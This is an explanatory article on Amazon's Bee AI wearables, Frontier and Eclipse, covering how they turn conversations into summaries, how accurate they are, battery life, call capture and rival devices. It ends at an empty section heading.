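# Amazon's Bee devices and the market for AI wearables that record conversations

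## The Bee devices and the market they entered

Bee is Amazon's brand of small devices that pick up the conversations around their user and turn them into written summaries, reminders and to-do lists. Each device has a microphone, a battery, a button and an indicator light but no screen, so the user reads the results in an app on a phone or computer. Startups created this kind of product, and Amazon entered the market in 2025 by buying one of them. On 15 October 2026 it announced the first new hardware from that purchase: Bee Frontier, a $74.99 wristband that also works as a clip, and Bee Eclipse, a $99.99 card that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone.

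Amazon's Bee devices are inexpensive, come in two forms, and link to the company's voice assistant and shop. But Amazon's size may deter buyers, because they have to trust one of the world's largest retailers with their private conversations.

### What Amazon announced

Frontier succeeds Bee's first wristband. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) presents it as a device for "people on the go who want to stay present in the moment", and gives examples of what it should capture: the details of an important meeting, coffee plans made in passing, and a promise to buy dish soap. The last example only makes sense for a device that stays on through much of the day, because nobody would think to start recording before making such a promise. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, likens Frontier to a fitness band but notes that it has no display or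 health tracking. A single button switches the microphone on and off.

Eclipse does the same work but mounts on a phone. It is about the size of a credit card, and Amazon argues that people already carry their phones, so they have nothing extra to remember. It may also suit people who do not want to wear a gadget. In the announcement's example, a user turns Eclipse on for a phone call with family or friends about a holiday, and afterwards has a note of everyone's preferred arrival times and favourite restaurants. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026), the device can process both sides of a phone call as well as conversations in person. Amazon says Bee prompts the user to get permission from the other people on the call each time a recording starts.

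Both devices use the same software. It writes summaries using templates for occasions such as lectures or brainstorms, and it can draft follow-up emails and calendar invitations from what people said in a meeting. The launch also brought a desktop app and new links to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. Through Alexa+, the generative-AI version of Amazon's voice assistant, users can ask a speaker at home for a meeting summary or the title of a book a friend recommended. Amazon.com's home page can recommend products based on what users mention in conversation. Rao observes that transcription devices are already abundant and that Amazon is counting on these two links to persuade people to try its own. Most of these features cost extra. Buyers get conversation summaries and 14 days of history free, but links to other services require Bee Pro, a subscription that costs $11.99 a month.

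Frontier went on sale in Amazon's US store on the day of the announcement, while Eclipse was only "available soon". Amazon had still not announced a release date for Eclipse as of 19 October, according to EconoTimes, and Bee's home page, *Your personal wearable AI*, listed none in mid-November. No report of Eclipse reaching customers had appeared by early December 2026, so claims about its performance still rest on Amazon's own description.

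The United States is the only country where Amazon is known to sell either product. In the British magazine T3, Henderson's *Two Bees or not two Bees, that is the question* (2026) described the launch as one for "the US, at least". ケータイ Watch, a Japanese news site about mobile phones, reported in *米アマゾン、AIデバイス「Bee Frontier」「Bee Eclipse」を発表* (2026) that Amazon had disclosed nothing about a release in Japan. Before the launch, Bee said on its help pages that it shipped only to American addresses. Language is probably not the obstacle, since Bee lists support for 40 languages on the product page of its first wristband.

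### From startup to Amazon

Bee began as a San Francisco startup, legally named Bluush Inc., and closed a $7 million seed round in July 2024. Its co-founder and chief executive, Maria de Lourdes Zollo, said at the time that she wanted to build a "cloud mirror" of the user's phone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025). With access to the user's email and social media accounts, the software could give timely reminders and send messages on the user's behalf. A wristband with microphones added spoken conversations to this data. Bee's *Our mission is to build personal AI that puts people first* describes a small team with backgrounds at Twitter, TikTok, Uber and similar firms, and reports thousands of daily users.

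The founders showed the wristband, the Bee Pioneer, in January 2025 at CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas. In one of their examples, as Android Authority retold it, a wearer tells someone that they would like to look into a holiday in Africa, and Bee creates a task and schedules it without being asked. The Pioneer cost $49.99 and came with a clip as an alternative to the band. It also needed no paid subscription, which Notebookcheck thought made it one of the most affordable AI wearables on the market. SiliconANGLE credited the low price for Bee's apparent success compared with Humane and Rabbit, two better-known startups whose devices cost several times as much. That was a plausible guess in the summer of 2025, but the outlet gave no sales figures to support it.

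Zollo announced the sale to Amazon on LinkedIn on 22 July 2025. Amazon confirmed that it planned to buy the company and offered jobs to all of Bee's employees, but did not disclose the price. *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (Oreskovic, 2025) compared the deal with Amazon's earlier purchases of Ring and Eero, which gave it established lines of smart doorbells and home networking equipment. Amazon has had less success with devices worn on the body. It developed a health-tracking wristband, Halo, but closed the line in 2023 to cut costs (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup*). Bee's device is also worn on the wrist, but it does not take measurements of the body.

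Amazon gave its first update on Bee at the next CES, in January 2026. GeekWire read that week's announcements as part of an effort to catch up in consumer AI, where Amazon had struggled to match the momentum of OpenAI and Google. By then Bee had added several features, which Amazon set out in a post by the Bee team:

- Actions connects Bee to the user's email and calendar. When someone mentions a meeting that needs arranging, Bee can draft the invitation.
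- Daily Insights looks for patterns over weeks, including trends in the user's mood and changes in their relationships, and recommends personal goals.
- Voice Notes lets the user press the button and dictate a thought.
- Templates, which the post still described in the future tense, would fit each summary to its setting, for example by turning a lecture into a study plan.

In the same post, the team reported that many customers had bought Bee for meetings and lectures, then begun to ask it about the rest of their lives, such as which promises they had lost track of, how they really spent their time, and how they could communicate better. The team gave no numbers, and the company has an interest in this account because it wants customers to wear its device all day. The reported change does explain why Bee kept investing in features like Daily Insights, which have little to do with taking notes.

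As a startup, Bee competed by selling a $49.99 device with no monthly fee. Now an Amazon brand, it launched a more expensive device in October 2026, with a subscription for many of its functions. Bee told people who had bought a Pioneer before 15 October that they would keep their existing features free of charge, but that newer features such as the desktop app would require Bee Pro.

### Transcripts, summaries and ambient AI

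A transcript is a word-for-word written version of what people said. A summary is a shorter text that a language model writes from the conversation, and it may leave out most of what people said. Products differ in which of the two they show the user, how long they keep it, and whether they keep the audio. Without the audio, a user cannot check a transcript that looks wrong.

Speaker attribution, which engineers call diarization, assigns each stretch of speech to a person. If a colleague says "I'll send the contract on Friday" in a meeting and the software attributes the sentence to the user, it will put the colleague's task on the user's to-do list. Bee has new users train it on their voice during setup so that it can recognise the device's owner.

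Amazon says that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it. In its announcement, Amazon mostly calls this "processing", although it uses "recording" when explaining the permission prompt for calls. Bee still records conversations in the everyday sense, because it keeps the text. Deleting the audio therefore only partly helps someone who wanted no trace of a remark.

Amazon uses the term "ambient AI" for an assistant that gathers context in the background and offers help without being asked. At CES in January 2026, it applied the term to Ring cameras, Alexa+ and Bee, and defined it as products that are "there when you need them and disappear into the background" at other times. Before Amazon bought it, the startup Bee had promised an "ambient intelligence" that would feel "less like a tool and more like a trusted companion".

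An ordinary chatbot works from what the user types or says to it, but an ambient assistant needs a steady supply of information about the user's life, so that it has details such as a dinner invitation before the user thinks of asking. Email and calendars provide some of this information, but much of the rest exists only in speech. A company building such an assistant would therefore want its customers to wear a microphone for as many hours as possible.

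### All-day listening and session recording

In all-day listening, the user leaves the microphone on throughout the day, and software later picks out the important parts. In session recording, the user starts the device for one meeting, call or lecture and stops it at the end. The same hardware can often do both, but the two practices require different things of the device and of the people nearby.

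Battery life is one reason to buy a separate device for all-day listening. When Android Authority asked why Bee was not simply a phone app, it was told that constant listening would drain a phone or smartwatch battery too quickly. Any phone can record an hour's meeting, however, so makers of devices for session recording have to offer something else, such as a convenient way to capture phone calls.

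The two practices also differ in how they select what to keep. A person who presses a button at the start of a meeting has already decided that it is worth recording. All-day listening leaves that judgement to software, which has to distinguish a real commitment from a joke, a television programme or something said by a stranger at the next table. However, all-day listening can also capture remarks that nobody knew would matter. The start of a recording is a natural time to ask everyone present for permission, whereas someone who leaves a device on all day would have to ask each new person who comes within range.

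Bee users can record continuously or only when they choose. On the Pioneer, one press of the button starts recording and another stops it. If the user forgets to stop it, the device stops after a period of silence, which the user can set from five minutes to 24 hours. At five minutes, the Pioneer stops soon after a conversation ends, and the user has to start it again for the next one. At 24 hours, it will almost never stop on its own. Frontier has a similar timer. Describing Bee as "always listening" is therefore accurate for only some customers.

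### Four kinds of product

Devices that process their users' speech with AI fall into four rough groups:

- All-day listeners stay on in the background and build up a searchable memory of the user's life. Frontier belongs here, as do the pendants from Omi and from Limitless, a startup that Meta has since bought.
- Note-taking recorders capture one session at a time and usually keep the audio file. The Plaud Note Pro is a prominent example. Cervantes (2026), in *I tried the Soulog Sense*, reviews another, a $139.99 recorder that attaches magnetically to a phone and can double as a card holder.
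- Companions talk back. Friend, a pendant, listens to its wearer's day and comments on it in messages to the wearer's phone, and its maker sells it as company more than as an aid to memory.
- General assistant devices answer questions and carry out requests, as a phone assistant would. The best-known is the $699 Humane AI Pin, which Oreskovic counts among the category's "notable flops" and which is no longer on sale. A newer one is Button, which clips to a shirt and answers when the wearer presses it and speaks, according to Y Combinator's *Button Computer*, a profile on the startup investor's website.

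Humane's failure is weaker evidence about Bee than it may seem, because the Pin was a general assistant and had to outperform its owner's phone at things the phone already did. Bee depends on the phone and adds one function to it. It is more comparable to the other devices that listen all day and, since October 2026, to the note-taking recorders.

Eclipse is the reason to compare Bee with recorders as well. Amazon says Eclipse works like Frontier, but its shape, its place on the phone and the example of the holiday call are all typical of recorders. One competitor is Pocket, a $129 recorder that also attaches magnetically to a phone. *Pocket's MagSafe Recorder for Offline Conversations*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, attributes Pocket's appeal to recording phone calls, doctor's appointments and in-person sales visits, which meeting software cannot capture.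 Pocket has a special microphone that picks up both sides of a call without speakerphone. Eclipse would do much the same job for about $30 less than Pocket and $40 less than the Soulog Sense, before any subscription. But it deletes the audio, so a salesperson or patient who wanted to replay the other person's exact words would have only Bee's text.

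## How Bee turns speech into summaries, and how accurate it is

Bee users cannot replay a conversation, so they must rely on the software's text. The software produces this text in several steps, each using the output of the one before. An invented example shows where errors can occur. Maya is wearing a Frontier in a café with a radio on. Her friend Tom says, "I'll book the train if you call Priya about the keys before Thursday." Ideally, Maya's to-do list would show one task, to call Priya by Wednesday.

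### From the button to the server

Maya starts by pressing the button, which turns on the microphones and an indicator light. According to Bee, Pioneer owners could also set a double press to process or bookmark a conversation. These controls help because the software otherwise has to work out where one conversation ends and the next begins. If it treated Maya's chat with Tom and a later phone call as one conversation, the summary might mix the two.

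If Maya forgets to switch off the microphone, Frontier's silence timer may not do it for her. Amazon says the timer responds to an absence of sound, so the café radio might keep the device running long after Tom has left.

The microphones turn the sound in the café into a digital signal. In open air, speech gets about 6 decibels quieter each time the speaker's distance from the microphone doubles. Tom's voice from across the table is therefore fainter at Maya's wrist than her own, and the radio may drown it out. Two microphones can help because a voice from one side reaches one slightly before the other, and software can use that delay to strengthen sound from that direction.

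Amazon says Frontier's "advanced noise filtering" lets the device note what matters and ignore the rest, even in a crowded restaurant, but does not explain how the filtering works. Filtering can remove unwanted sound, but a language model has to judge later whether a sentence matters, because that depends on its meaning. Bee's claims have become slightly more modest. It promised "perfect understanding" for the Pioneer anywhere from a quiet office to a busy construction site. On a newer help page, Bee still mentions the construction site but has dropped the word "perfect".

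The device connects through an app on Maya's phone to Bee's servers, which do most of the processing. Bee wrote on the Pioneer's product page that it was testing models that could run locally but was not ready to release them widely. Bee engineer Steve Korshakov (2026) said in a conference talk, *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent*, that Bee relies on servers partly because a personal assistant should work all the time without draining its user's battery. Bee's server software has a persistent memory and can continue a task while the phone is offline, but new speech still has to reach it. It is unclear how much audio Frontier can hold when the phone is out of range.

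Korshakov said Bee also runs the AI models itself, because using another company's service would send unencrypted data outside the protected part of its system. This limits Bee's choice of models, since some of the strongest are available only through their makers' services.

### From sound to a labelled transcript

On the server, speech recognition software transcribes the audio during the conversation. *bee agent*, a program that an outside developer published on GitHub, receives this live transcript one utterance at a time, with a speaker label for each. When the name of OpenClaw, an AI agent, appears in the transcript, the program treats the next few seconds of speech as a command. It checks for both "openclaw" and "open claw", presumably because the transcript may contain either spelling.

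Speech recognition software often gets names wrong. It chooses between similar-sounding words partly by how common they are, so it might write "Priya" as "Freya". It can also miss short words in noise, and losing "before" from "before Thursday" would move Maya's deadline from Wednesday to Thursday. When two people talk at once, the microphone picks up their voices as one combined signal, and the software may mix up their words or miss one of the speakers.

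The software also has to work out who said each sentence. A common method converts each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that represents the sound of the voice, then groups stretches with similar numbers. The voice sample that Maya gave during setup identifies her group. Bee has no sample for Tom, so it has to get his name from elsewhere, such as Maya saying "Thanks, Tom". If the software attributes his sentence about the train to Maya, it will swap their tasks, giving her the train booking and him the call.

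It is harder to tell who said what in larger groups. On its AI transcription page, Google DeepMind advertises a model that handles pre-recorded audio in more than 85 languages, with timestamps for up to three speakers. A family dinner could easily have more. Bee runs its models itself, so Google's limit doesn't necessarily apply, but Bee's product pages don't list a speaker limit.

The café radio creates a different problem, because a newsreader's voice is real speech and a filter that preserves speech may let it through. The software then has to recognise from the sound or the content that the speaker is not in the room. Al-Sibai reports in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* that Zollo, Bee's co-founder, told The Verge the company was working on "liveness detection" for this purpose. It is unclear whether Frontier has it.

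### Summaries, to-dos and memory

A language model then summarizes the labelled transcript. Amazon says Bee also uses information from connected apps, which could help it fill gaps. For example, a calendar entry for a weekend trip might show which train Tom meant. But the model may still leave out the sentence Maya needed.

Bee's summaries may also include things nobody said. Al-Sibai describes a month-long test of the Pioneer by Victoria Song, a New York-based reviewer at The Verge. After a bus ride, the app wrongly inferred that Song had a patient in Louisiana who was going to harm someone. It later suggested that she follow up with the patient.

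To suggest a to-do, the software has to find a commitment, identify whose it is and extract any deadline. In Tom's sentence, it should also detect the word "if", because Tom will book the train only once Maya has called Priya. Bee can then draft an email or a calendar invitation. A wrong email is a more serious error than a wrong item on Maya's private list, because it could mislead someone else instead of just wasting a little of her time.

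An audience member asked Korshakov what would stop an AI agent from damaging files or databases. Korshakov favoured keeping agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can affect. When an agent needs to change something outside it, he said, the request should go through an intermediary. He did not specify how the intermediary would decide what to approve. A sandbox would also do little to stop an email that names the wrong person if Maya approves it without noticing the mistake.

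The last step is long-term memory. Besides conversations, Bee stores "facts" about its user. Bee's developer guide explains how to list and export these facts. It also describes a fast default search, with the example "project roadmap", and a slower "neural" search that looks for related meanings and can take a question such as "What do you know about me?" Amazon says Bee also combines months of conversations with email, calendar and health data to look for patterns.

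Errors in memory can do more damage because they last. If the invented patient became a stored fact, Bee might use it in answers weeks later. As a partial safeguard, the Pioneer's app prompted users at eight every evening to confirm or reject things it had inferred. Al-Sibai reports that many were plainly wrong. Song could easily reject the invented patient in Louisiana, but users would find it harder to catch a wrong date or a slightly altered promise, which are the details they bought Bee to remember.

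Small error rates at each step add up. Suppose the software transcribes the important words correctly in 95% of spoken promises, attributes 90% of those to the right person, and turns 90% of those into the right task. The to-do list would then be right for about 77% of promises (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90), and the other 23% would be missing or wrong. These numbers do not come from tests of Bee.

### Ten million tokens a year

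Korshakov estimates that one Bee wearer usually captures about ten million tokens a year. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much speech the system handles:

- 10,000,000 tokens ÷ 365 days = about 27,400 tokens a day
- 27,400 tokens × 0.75 words per token = about 20,500 words a day
- 20,500 words ÷ 150 words a minute = about 137 minutes, or 2 hours 17 minutes, of speech a day

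The ratio of 0.75 words per token is a rule of thumb for English, and 150 words a minute is an ordinary conversational pace. The calculation also assumes that the person wears Bee every day and that every token comes from transcribed speech. Someone who used it only on 250 working days would need to capture 3 hours 20 minutes of speech on each day to reach the same total. If Korshakov's count includes speaker labels or summaries, the amount of speech is smaller. He did not explain how he made the estimate or say how much usage differs between wearers.

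Even so, the total is more than an occasional meeting would produce, and it includes other people's words as well as the wearer's. If Maya's summaries for a day came to 500 words, they would be about one-fortieth as long as the speech they summarized, so the software would have to leave out most of what was said. Rereading a year of transcripts for every question would be slow and expensive, so an assistant of this kind needs stored facts and a way to search.

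### How to measure accuracy

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a reference transcript that a person has made by listening to the audio, then count three kinds of error: words that the software replaced with others (S), words that it left out (D) and words that it added (I). If the reference has N words, then:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Tom's sentence has 13 words. If the software leaves out "the" both times, the error rate is 2/13, or about 15%, but the meaning stays the same. If it writes "Freya" instead of "Priya", the error rate is only 1/13, or about 8%, but Maya may call the wrong person. If a wearer captures 20,500 words a day, a 5% error rate would mean about 1,000 errors daily. Most might be harmless, but no one could tell from the rate alone how many affected a name, a date or a "not".

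Researchers measure speaker attribution separately, with the diarization error rate. They add up the time during which the software missed speech, detected speech where there was none, or chose the wrong speaker, and divide it by the total speaking time. At 2 hours 17 minutes of speech a day, a rate of 10% would mean about 14 minutes of errors. Neither measure necessarily reveals the problem with the radio. If the reference transcript includes the newsreader, a perfect transcription of the news is scored as error-free, even if the software then adds a headline to Maya's to-do list.

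Bee's product pages give neither rate. Results for other transcription systems would be a poor substitute, because accuracy depends on the distance to the microphone, the noise, the number of speakers and the language. A single average across the 40 languages Bee lists could also be misleading, because speech recognition software is generally more accurate in languages for which its developers had more training recordings.

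### What reviewers found

Without published error rates, buyers have to rely mostly on reviews. In *Bee Here Now*, a column published ten days after Frontier's launch, M.G. Siegler (2026) describes using one he bought himself and says he was "honestly shocked" at how good it was. After a short setup to recognise his voice, Bee identified his family members by name, although he had not given it samples of their voices. He found the summaries "maybe not 100% accurate" but close enough to jog his memory, and in one case, at a hotel bar, the summary matched his recollection.

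Siegler doesn't mention comparing Bee's summaries with a recording or a transcript made by hand. A user who checks summaries against memory can notice only mistakes about things they remember. Siegler had also owned the device for at most ten days, which was too short a time to find out how well Bee retrieves details of a conversation from months earlier.

Song wore the older Pioneer for a month, while Bee was still a startup, and had a much worse experience. The software confused Song with other people and treated television dialogue and the lyrics of a Kendrick Lamar song as real conversation. The daily summaries also seemed to include details from conversations that took place while Song believed the device was muted. Al-Sibai does not explain why. Song did find the summaries of work meetings convenient. Meetings are probably easier for the software, since people tend to take turns and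 say what they are going to do.

Bee probably improved between the two reviews, since Frontier is newer hardware and language models have advanced quickly. But Siegler does not say whether he wore Frontier near a television or in a noisy group, so his review cannot show whether Amazon has solved the problems Song found.

Other reviewers also liked the Pioneer. Android Authority's writer was impressed by a hands-on session (*I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025*, 2025), but a trade show offers little chance to see how a device works in everyday use. After Amazon bought Bee, Corey Quinn called it "distressingly, upsettingly good" in *Skeptic's hands-on review*. Each of the four reviews gives one person's impressions, and none counts errors.

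Bee's home page includes customer praise that the company selected. One hearing-impaired customer calls the device one of the most helpful tools in their daily life. Someone who missed part of a conversation may benefit more from a summary than other users, but will also find it harder to notice its mistakes.

### What users lose without the audio

Siegler mentions in passing that Bee can make recordings as well as summaries, but Amazon says that Bee never stores audio and that nobody can access or share it. Bee's instructions for exporting data support Amazon's account, since they cover conversations, facts and to-dos as text files and do not mention audio. Siegler does not describe playing back a recording, and he may have meant the full transcripts, which new customers can see during a free 30-day trial of Bee Pro.

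Amazon's account is therefore more likely to be correct, at least about what users can obtain. Outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the servers delete all audio, because users can see that an export contains no sound files but cannot see what has happened on the server.

If Maya and Tom later disagree about who was supposed to call Priya, the transcript might contain the mistake that caused the argument. On Bee Basic, Maya wouldn't have a transcript at all, because Bee provides them only to Pro subscribers, so she could check the summary only against her memory.

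Vibe, which makes a competing recorder called the Vibe Dot, uses this weakness in its marketing. The Dot keeps every recording in its 64 gigabytes of built-in storage. Vibe argues that people in sales, law, healthcare and consulting often need the original audio to settle a dispute. Vibe has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its argument is sound for anyone who needs exact words.

Bee deletes its audio mainly for privacy reasons, not to save storage space. Korshakov estimates that a wearer captures about 830 hours of speech a year. At 64 kilobits a second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, that would take up about 24 gigabytes, and the Dot could hold more than two years of it.

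Mistakes are also harder to correct later without the original audio, which a company could run through better software to replace a faulty transcript. Bee can rewrite an old summary from the stored text, but it cannot recover a name that the first transcript got wrong. No one can calculate a word error rate for past conversations either, because that requires listening to them. Bee has also promised not to train AI models on its users' data, so it has to find and fix errors with recordings from other sources.

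The benefit of keeping no audio is that nobody can leak or demand a recording. Apple makes this argument for Siri Recap, a feature of its newest watches that summarises conversations. Unlike Bee, Siri Recap also keeps no transcript, and Apple describes the result as a brief, high-level summary to help jog the user's memory. Bee Pro's transcripts are more useful for finding a particular remark, but they leave a detailed written record of what people said, with no audio to check it against.

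## Wristband, phone attachment, pendant, pin or earbuds

The accuracy of Bee's text depends partly on where the device sits, because the software cannot summarise words the microphone did not pick up. Position and shape also affect how long the battery lasts, whether the device can capture phone calls, who notices it, and whether the owner has it with them when someone says something worth recording. Choosing a position to improve one of these often makes another worse.

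### Distance from the mouth

An earbud might sit 12 centimetres from its wearer's mouth, a pendant 25 and a wristband 50. If sound drops by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, the wearer's voice would be about 12 decibels quieter at the wristband than at the earbud. These distances are rough, and a wrist may rest on a café table one minute and hang below it, inside a sleeve, the next.

A pendant usually picks up its wearer's voice more loudly than other people's because it is closer to the wearer's mouth. If Tom sits a metre from Maya, a pendant on her chest would pick up her voice about 12 decibels louder than his. If she rested her wrist on the table halfway between them, a wristband would pick up both voices at a similar level, which suits a product that should note other people's promises as well as the wearer's. However, the pendant's imbalance can help the software work out who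 is speaking, since the loudest voice is usually the wearer's.

Frontier's buyers can choose between the two positions. Romero (2026) writes in *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say* that the wristband "works just fine clipped to a shirt". Clipped near the collar, it would be about as close to the mouth as a pendant. Bee suggested clipping the older Pioneer to a belt or pocket, where it is further from the mouth and clothing can rub against the microphones.

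The Note Pro from Plaud, which specialises in note-taking recorders, is a slim card with four MEMS microphones (tiny microphones made from silicon) and a "voice pickup unit", according to Horne (2026) in *Rare deal drops the Plaud Note Pro to just $159.99*. Software can pick out a voice from one direction more precisely with four microphones than with Frontier's two, because it has more arrival times to compare. The user can also put the card in the middle of a meeting table.

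### What the battery figures mean

Amazon promises up to seven days of battery life for Frontier and more than 21 for Eclipse. Rao attributes the difference to Eclipse's larger size. A card has room for a wide, flat battery that would not fit in a wristband's small capsule. But Amazon does not say how many hours of listening a day either figure is based on. If it expects people to use Eclipse mainly for calls and meetings, some of the difference may come from assuming lighter use.

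Bee was only slightly more specific about the Pioneer, giving its battery life as seven days, or "160+ hours", and saying this made "continuous AI presence" possible. The second figure could come from a test with the microphone always on, or it could just be the first figure converted into hours, since a week has 168.

Makers of recorders often give separate battery life figures for recording and standby, and the two can differ greatly. A shop listing for Plaud's original Note, CatalogAPI's *PLAUD AI NOTE Voice Recorder with MagSafe Case*, gives up to 30 hours of recording and up to 60 days of standby, which is 48 times as long.

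The newer Note Pro is a useful comparison for Eclipse, because both are about the size of a credit card. Plaud gives it a 50-hour battery on a sales page, *Recording device for phone calls (iPhone & Android)*. Eclipse's 21 days could mean several things:

- Listening around the clock: 21 days × 24 hours = 504 hours
- Listening for 16 waking hours a day: 21 × 16 = 336 hours
- Listening for as long as the Note Pro records: 50 hours ÷ 21 days = about 2 hours 23 minutes a day

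The first would be ten times the Note Pro's figure, which is hard to believe for a device of similar size. The last is more plausible and is close to the 2 hours 17 minutes of daily speech implied by Korshakov's estimate of ten million tokens a year, although the microphone also has to stay on through the pauses. If Eclipse can listen for 50 hours in total, someone who leaves it on for eight hours a day would have to charge it about once a week.

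The comparison is only a rough guide, because the Note Pro writes audio to its own storage, while Bee's hardware has to send it to a phone. Compressing and transmitting audio generally takes more power than running a microphone. A device can save a lot of energy by keeping one microphone on and starting the rest of its electronics only when it detects a voice. Its battery would then last longer in a quiet week than in a week of meetings, even if the owner never switched it off.

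Frontier would need some such method to last a week of all-day use. At 16 hours a day, a week comes to 112 hours, more than twice the Note Pro's figure, and Frontier's battery is probably smaller. The silence timer also helps. On the Pioneer, it switched the microphone off after 15 minutes without sound by default. There is little independent evidence about Frontier's battery. Siegler does not mention it, and the customer who calls battery life "exceptional" on Bee's home page was reviewing the Pioneer.

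### The other half of a phone call

The clearest reason to attach a device to a phone is to record calls, which an ordinary app can't do. Hedy's *Recording Phone Calls*, a help page for a note-taking app, explains that such apps use the phone's microphone and that neither iOS nor Android gives them access to call audio. An incoming call also interrupts Hedy's recording of a meeting.

A separate device can get around this limit in two ways. The simpler one is to put the call on speakerphone and record it with ordinary microphones. This works with almost any recorder, but everyone nearby can hear the caller.

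The other is a contact microphone, which measures vibrations in a solid object instead of sound in the air. When a caller speaks, the earpiece makes the body of the phone vibrate slightly, and a sensor pressed against the back can convert those vibrations into a signal. According to Sacra's *Pocket's contact mic bypasses OS limits*, the rival recorder Pocket works this way: the user attaches it to the phone and presses one button, and it picks up both people on the call through the phone's body. Sacra regards this as Pocket's clearest hardware advantage, particularly for private calls in public places. Horne reports that the Note Pro also has a contact sensor for calls.

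Bee says on its home page that its technology "processes both sides of every call", but neither Bee nor Amazon explains how Eclipse picks up the caller's voice. Eclipse probably uses a contact microphone, since it sits in the same place as Pocket and Amazon's example of a holiday-planning call does not mention speakerphone. However, Amazon does not mention a contact microphone, and it says Eclipse "works like Bee Frontier", for which it lists only two microphones and noise filtering.

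If Eclipse has a contact microphone, it could record a call that its owner takes on a train with the phone held to the ear. Without one, the owner would have to use speakerphone, and a Frontier on the wrist could also record the call. A reviewer could test this by making one call with the speakerphone off.

Either method would probably fail with earphones. When someone takes a call on wireless earbuds, the caller's voice plays in the earbuds, so the phone neither vibrates with it nor plays it aloud. HiDock, which sells recording equipment, describes the same problem with calls on computers, where a recorder on the desk captures only half of the conversation. It offers its H1 Lite, which records calls over Bluetooth earphones, as a solution. Unless Eclipse gets the audio some other way, Bee's "every call" excludes calls on earbuds, which many people use for their longest conversations.

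### Wearing it, carrying it and noticing it

A worn device is most useful when nobody expects to need a record. Siegler's Frontier summarised a conversation at a hotel bar, and the summary became useful only because the hotel charged him for a drink he said he had not ordered.

The owner has to be wearing the device at the time, however, and is more likely to forget it after taking it off. Frontier is rated IP67, so its owner can wash up or get caught in the rain without removing it. The 6 means that dust cannot get in, and the 7 that the device can survive half an hour under a metre of fresh water. Bee warned Pioneer owners not to swim or shower with theirs. Frontier also needs charging much less often than nightly, if Amazon's figure holds up in all-day use.

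Frontier has no display or health sensors, so it cannot replace a watch or fitness tracker. Someone who already wears one has to put Frontier on the other wrist or clip it to their clothes. Siegler likes that Frontier is simple, with one button and no speaker. He argues that Humane's pin failed because it was "roughly ten times too complicated".

Eclipse takes up space on the phone instead of the body. It attaches to phones with magnets for Apple's MagSafe system or the similar Qi2 standard, according to Romero. Owners of other phones would probably need a magnetic case. Wireless chargers and card holders use the same spot, so people who charge wirelessly at night may have to take Eclipse off and remember to put it back on in the morning. Amazon's promise of "nothing extra to remember" is therefore most convincing for people who charge by cable.

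A phone also spends much of the day in a pocket or bag, where fabric muffles speech. When it lies face up on a table, Eclipse is underneath it. So Eclipse is less suitable than Frontier for all-day listening, despite having three times the claimed battery life. It should work better for calls and for meetings where the owner puts the phone face down.

A device's shape also affects whether other people notice it. Frontier looks like a fitness band, which few people would suspect of recording them. A pendant on the chest is more conspicuous, and Siegler thought Friend's was "too cute" and perhaps "too creepy". When Eclipse's owner holds the phone to their ear, people nearby may see the light on the back, but the person on the other end of the call cannot.

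Earbuds sit close to the mouth, but people often take them out to talk to someone, because leaving them in can suggest that the wearer is not paying attention. Plaud addresses this by letting the charging case record as well. Oberoi (2026), in *Plaud's new earbuds take notes, then take action*, reports that the Plaud One earbuds have a built-in 4G connection, so they can upload conversations without a phone if the owner pays for wireless service. Plaud published almost nothing about how they sound, and Oberoi concluded that they are "an AI product first and an earbud second", which is a drawback for anyone who would have to give up a better pair to wear them.

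### The devices compared

The table uses the makers' own figures. Three of the products need a short introduction:

- The Plaud NotePin S is a small capsule that Plaud launched in January 2026. It has two microphones, and its owner can wear it on a clip, magnetic pin, lanyard or wristband.
- Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, gave the pendant's battery life as about 15 hours when he unveiled it in 2024.
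- The Index 01 is a ring that the smartwatch brand Pebble announced in December 2025. It records only while the wearer holds down a button, and its battery is not rechargeable.

The figures for Friend and the Index 01 date from those announcements, and the finished products may differ. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. In the table, devices with only ordinary microphones are assumed to pick up a caller only over speakerphone.

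| Device | Position | Battery | Phone calls | Local storage | Indicator light | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | Wrist or clothing | Up to 7 days; daily listening not stated | Speakerphone only | No figure; audio deleted after processing | Yes | All day |
| Bee Eclipse | Back of phone | More than 21 days; daily listening not stated | Both sides; method not stated | No figure; audio deleted after processing | Yes | Sessions; can also run all day |
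| Plaud Note Pro | Table or phone | 50 hours | Both sides, with contact sensor | 64 GB | Small screen shows status | Sessions |
| Plaud NotePin S | Clothing, neck or wrist | 20 hours of recording | Speakerphone only | 64 GB | Yes | Sessions |
| Plaud One | Ears, or charging case nearby | — | — | — | — | Sessions, with a lasting memory |
| Friend | Neck | About 15 hours | Speakerphone only | — | — | All day |
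| Pebble Index 01 | Finger | 12 to 15 hours of recording in total | Wearer's own notes only | About 5 minutes | Yes, rarely lit | Short spoken notes |

Local storage matters most when the phone is out of reach. A Note Pro can record a meeting in a building with no signal and upload it later. It has as much storage as the Vibe Dot, so the battery would run out long before the space did. The Index 01 needs very little storage or battery power because its owner raises a hand to the mouth and speaks for a few seconds at a time, but it can't capture what other people have promised.

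Among these devices, Frontier's closest rival is Friend, since both stay on through the day. If both makers' figures are accurate, Friend needs charging every night and Frontier only once a week. Eclipse's closest rival is the Note Pro, which has twice as many microphones as Frontier, has a confirmed way to capture calls and keeps a copy of the audio. Eclipse may last longer between charges, but nobody can compare the two properly until Amazon publishes Eclipse's listening hours.

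### Phones, computers and watches that buyers already own

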